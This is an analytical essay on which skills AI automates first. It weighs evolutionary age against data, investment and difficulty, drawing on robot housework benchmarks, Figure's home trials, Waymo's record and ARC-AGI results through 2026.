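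A robot that did each step as reliably as the RoboEval winner would finish a 15-step chore 90 per cent of the time, so long chores must involve more than a series of short tasks. He et al. mention research in which finishing one step did not leave the robot ready for the next. The robot also has to remember what it has done, because a kitchen can look much the same at different stages of a chore. Success rates vary widely between chores. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists results in which a robot laid floor tiles in all ten attempts but cooked bacon in only two.

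More training helps. The 2025 winners had concluded that their first model was undertrained, so they spent most of their effort in 2026 on longer, more efficient training (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). On the 50 chores that appeared in both contests, with the same human demonstrations, the share of goals achieved rose from 26 to 37 per cent. The investment explanation predicts this kind of improvement, but the model still failed to achieve most of the goals.

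### Language models as robot controllers

General-purpose language models can now do some of these chores. Larchenko and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 14 of them, giving it the robot's observations and software tools to move the robot. Astra achieved 64 per cent of the goals, compared with 11 per cent for the model they had trained to control the robot. The comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage because they picked the 14 chores on which it had done better in trials. But another Astra system, described by He and colleagues, completed 37 per cent of all 100 chores, with one attempt at each, after studying human demonstrations.

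That system took more than 400 minutes per chore, including preparation, while people steering the simulated robot took about six. Scott Alexander suggested that people play chess with brains built for other things. A language model that reasons its way through cooking has the opposite problem, because it uses abstract thought to do what animals do without thinking.

Housework is hard for robots partly because it requires planning. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports that a trained robot model working alone completed 7 of 100 attempts at five chores, while a larger system that directed trained models completed 37. The rest of the difficulty is more physical. In one test in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), AI models had to find a seat and sit on it. All of them, including Astra, failed every time, although Google's Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 centimetres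 and tried to sit down in seven of eight attempts.

Even among physical skills, AI seems to acquire the simpler ones first. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), the three strongest AI agents succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts at moving objects from place to place, which many animals can do, but in only 11 per cent of attempts at using tools, which few animals do.

### Robots in real homes

Testing a robot in only one home can overstate its ability. In the simulated homes of *HomeLoop* (2026), Google's Gemma model completed 60.3 per cent of a set of tasks in the main test house, but only 42.0 per cent in ten other homes. A simple scripted program could do all of the tasks, so they were still possible in the new homes.

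In September 2026 the robot company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 real homes around San Francisco that the robot had never entered. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold a towel and put it in a basket. There was no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if anyone had to step in for safety. The robot had practised the three chores elsewhere, but not with these toys, towels or beds. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent.

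Figure also tested a second network on the same robot, with the same design and practice data. The only difference was that this network, unlike Helix 2.5, had not first trained on a huge collection of recordings of human behaviour. Its success rate was 9 per cent. Figure ran the test itself and chose the chores, but this is still the best evidence that a shortage of data has held robots back.

Robots seem to need far more data than people do, though. Figure says it collects 2,100 hours of human behaviour every hour, which is more than all the demonstrations for the BEHAVIOR Challenge (about 1,950 hours). A five-year-old has been awake for roughly 20,000 hours, which Figure would collect in less than ten hours at that rate, and most five-year-olds can put toys in a basket in any house. So more data can close much of the gap in performance, but it doesn't explain why people need so little.

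Hardware is a weaker explanation for robots' failures at ordinary chores. The BEHAVIOR robots fail most of the time even in a simulator, where motors don't wear out, and people completed the same chores by controlling the same simulated robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites an assessment that NEO, 1X's home robot, still needs a remote operator for most tasks. If a person can do a chore by controlling the robot, its body is good enough for that chore. Hardware matters more for delicate work. In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure credits touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms with letting an earlier model pick out individual pills.

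### Driving

Self-driving cars have moved well beyond the plateau Alexander described in 2017. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week. The company analysed over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). According to Stanford HAI, the cars mostly operate in areas with good weather, and people can take over remotely when necessary.

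On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

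The cars in the freeway incidents lacked an understanding of why the police were there, which is closer to social reasoning than to anything a squirrel does on a branch. Vision and steering don't appear to have failed, since a car that tries to get around a police car has presumably detected it.

Driving depends heavily on perception, so its automation counts against the view that old skills will be automated last. Hardware was never the obstacle, because people could already drive the cars. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and reaching its current level took many years of spending and recorded driving, which fits the explanations based on data and investment. But driving is also physically simple. A car needs only steering, acceleration and braking, while the model that He and colleagues trained has to output 23 numbers for each movement of its robot. Success on the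 road is therefore weak evidence that manual skills will be easy to automate.

### What happened with vision

Computer vision is the best precedent for AI learning a basic skill quickly. Cameras were already good enough in 2012, and the sudden improvement came from graphics processors and ImageNet's more than a million labelled photographs. Although vision had evolved over half a billion years, naming objects was not especially hard to learn once there was enough data and computing power.

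Figure's jump from 9 to 56 per cent could be the start of a similar change in robotics. But while a network can learn something about objects everywhere from one photograph, a recording of a hand doesn't show how hard it grips. A robot also has to act on what it sees, and each mistake changes what it has to do next.

Naming objects is only one part of vision. According to Stanford HAI, the best model in early 2026 read analog clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people. Reading a clock is a recent skill, but it takes little more than judging the length and angle of two lines and applying a simple rule. AI is also beginning to learn how objects behave. In a test of more than 18,000 videos made by Google's Veo 3, the model could simulate floating objects and solve mazes without specific training. But a robot needs to predict exactly where a real floating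 object will go, which is harder than making a convincing video of one.

### Puzzles that untrained people can solve

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests, which consist of unfamiliar visual puzzles that require hardly any knowledge. For years people found them much easier than AI did. In the 2025 contest on the second version, the best entry scored 24 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, four teams passed 85 per cent and the best reached 91.25 per cent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

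The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of simple games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. The leading models of the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls scandalous for such a capable model. The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

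Forgetting caused much of AI models' trouble with ARC-AGI-3, which had looked like a clear example of complex cognition without the basics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when that grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

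In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent when it could also keep its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2 per cent. A weakness that had seemed deep mostly disappeared in about six months. None of the four explanations in the table predicted that a change in memory settings would raise scores so much.

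Astra also needed fewer actions than the median player on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and took the median among those who finished each level. The original standard, the second-best player, was harder to beat, but ARC Prize found that it depended too much on luck (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

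Astra's notes suggest that it solved the games by inventing a compact notation for the position of each object and the effect of each move, then planning in that notation. People may do something similar, but they can also see what is happening by looking at the screen. Astra may have made up for weak visual intuition with strong symbolic reasoning, much as it did when it controlled a robot.

### Learning from few examples

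A person can learn a new game in ten minutes after at most a few decades of experience, but a language model that learns it equally fast has first been trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. Erdil suggests that much of the brain's advantage may come from being able to train a very large network on little data, partly by activating only a small part of the network at a time.

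Some researchers are trying to reduce the amount of data AI needs. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on roughly a thousand puzzles and no text. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44 per cent of the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI test but only 7 per cent in the second. Faisal reports that by December another small network trained from scratch had reached 35.69 per cent on the second test's public leaderboard. These networks can do only one kind of puzzle, but their progress suggests that current methods can learn from little data.

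### Learning on the job

Learning on the job is a separate problem, because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use. The notes and saved reasoning that helped Astra only partly make up for this.

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build AI that never stops learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any mind, partly because it contains so many other minds. Whatever an AI learns in advance will therefore be a rough approximation, and the AI has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

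Sutton calls it "a big mistake" to rely on artificial training data. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Nobody could produce the right training data without first working out how the drone should fly, but the drone could learn from its own attempts. The interviewer objected that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to keep correcting those simulators whenever they differed from real roads, and asked whether only problems that can attract such a team are worth solving.

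The main technical obstacle is that training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before. Sutton considers this "totally curable" with ideas from continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting some of a network's least useful units. The company aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, but it has not yet demonstrated one.

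Of the abilities discussed here, learning on the job best fits the difficulty explanation. Models get an enormous amount of experience from their users, and they don't need hands to learn from it. Leading companies would also profit greatly from a solution. The obstacle seems to be the lack of a reliable method. But learning on the job is useful for mathematics as well as for finding food, so its absence doesn't show that old skills are harder than new ones.

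### Scoring Erdil's ranking

The table compares Erdil's forecasts of December 2024 with the situation two years on.

| Work | Forecast | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science | Early | AI proves famous conjectures |
| AI research | Early | OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours |
| Software engineering | Early | AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people steer or contribute to most changes |
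| Novels, music and digital images | Early | AI produces all three, but its share of the work is unclear |
| Senior management | Large parts early | No clear evidence |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Later | People still do nearly all of it |

The order is right wherever there is enough evidence to judge. AI has advanced further in mathematics than most people expected. But it has automated tasks more than whole jobs, and none of the models Hong tested worked to the standard of an employee.

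The forecast was also less risky than it looks, because by the time Erdil made it, AI had already outperformed an Olympiad gold medallist on competition problems and no robot was close to fixing a sink. Driving is the main problem for his theory. He expected any job that relies heavily on perception and movement to be hard to automate, yet driverless taxis are already replacing some drivers' work in several cities, while no company has replaced its senior managers with AI.

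The other explanations would have produced nearly the same ranking. Mathematics and programming have plenty of text to learn from and answers that a computer can check, while plumbing has neither. Separating these explanations from Erdil's requires an old skill with plenty of data or a recent skill with very little. Vision and driving are old or partly old skills with plenty of data, and both were automated sooner than their age alone would suggest. AI is also improving quickly at household work as the data for it grows. On this evidence, the supply of data predicts the order of automation better than evolutionary age does, although age may help explain why some skills need so much data.

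### Does reasoning need an animal foundation?

This record could mean that complex cognition doesn't need the abilities animals have. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without seeing a board, moving a piece or studying a human game. The recent proofs go beyond anything in the text the models learned from, so copying cannot fully explain them. Mathematics and chess both have complete rules, and a system that knows those rules may not need a body.

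Outside such subjects, it seems more plausible that models rely on the animal foundation people already have. Human writing contains many conclusions that people reached by seeing and handling things, such as that glasses break when they fall. A model can learn these conclusions without having had those experiences. If so, it should do worst at things people rarely write down, such as how to shift one's weight when sitting. The failed attempts to sit down fit this prediction well, as does Figure's experiment, in which a robot improved most when it learned from recordings of people who already had the skills.

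The second reading explains where models' everyday knowledge came from better than it predicts where they will get stuck. Better memory removed most of the weakness on ARC-AGI-3, and human recordings removed much of the weakness in unfamiliar homes. If developers can keep supplying missing abilities in ways like these, the lack of an animal foundation will slow AI's progress in physical work but won't permanently limit it.

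A system that learned mainly from its own experience, as Sutton and Javed propose, would better test whether complex cognition depends on basic abilities. If it had to master perception and movement before it could reason about everyday life, then the basics do come first for a mind that starts from nothing. Language models would have skipped that stage only because they learned from text written by people who had already been through it.
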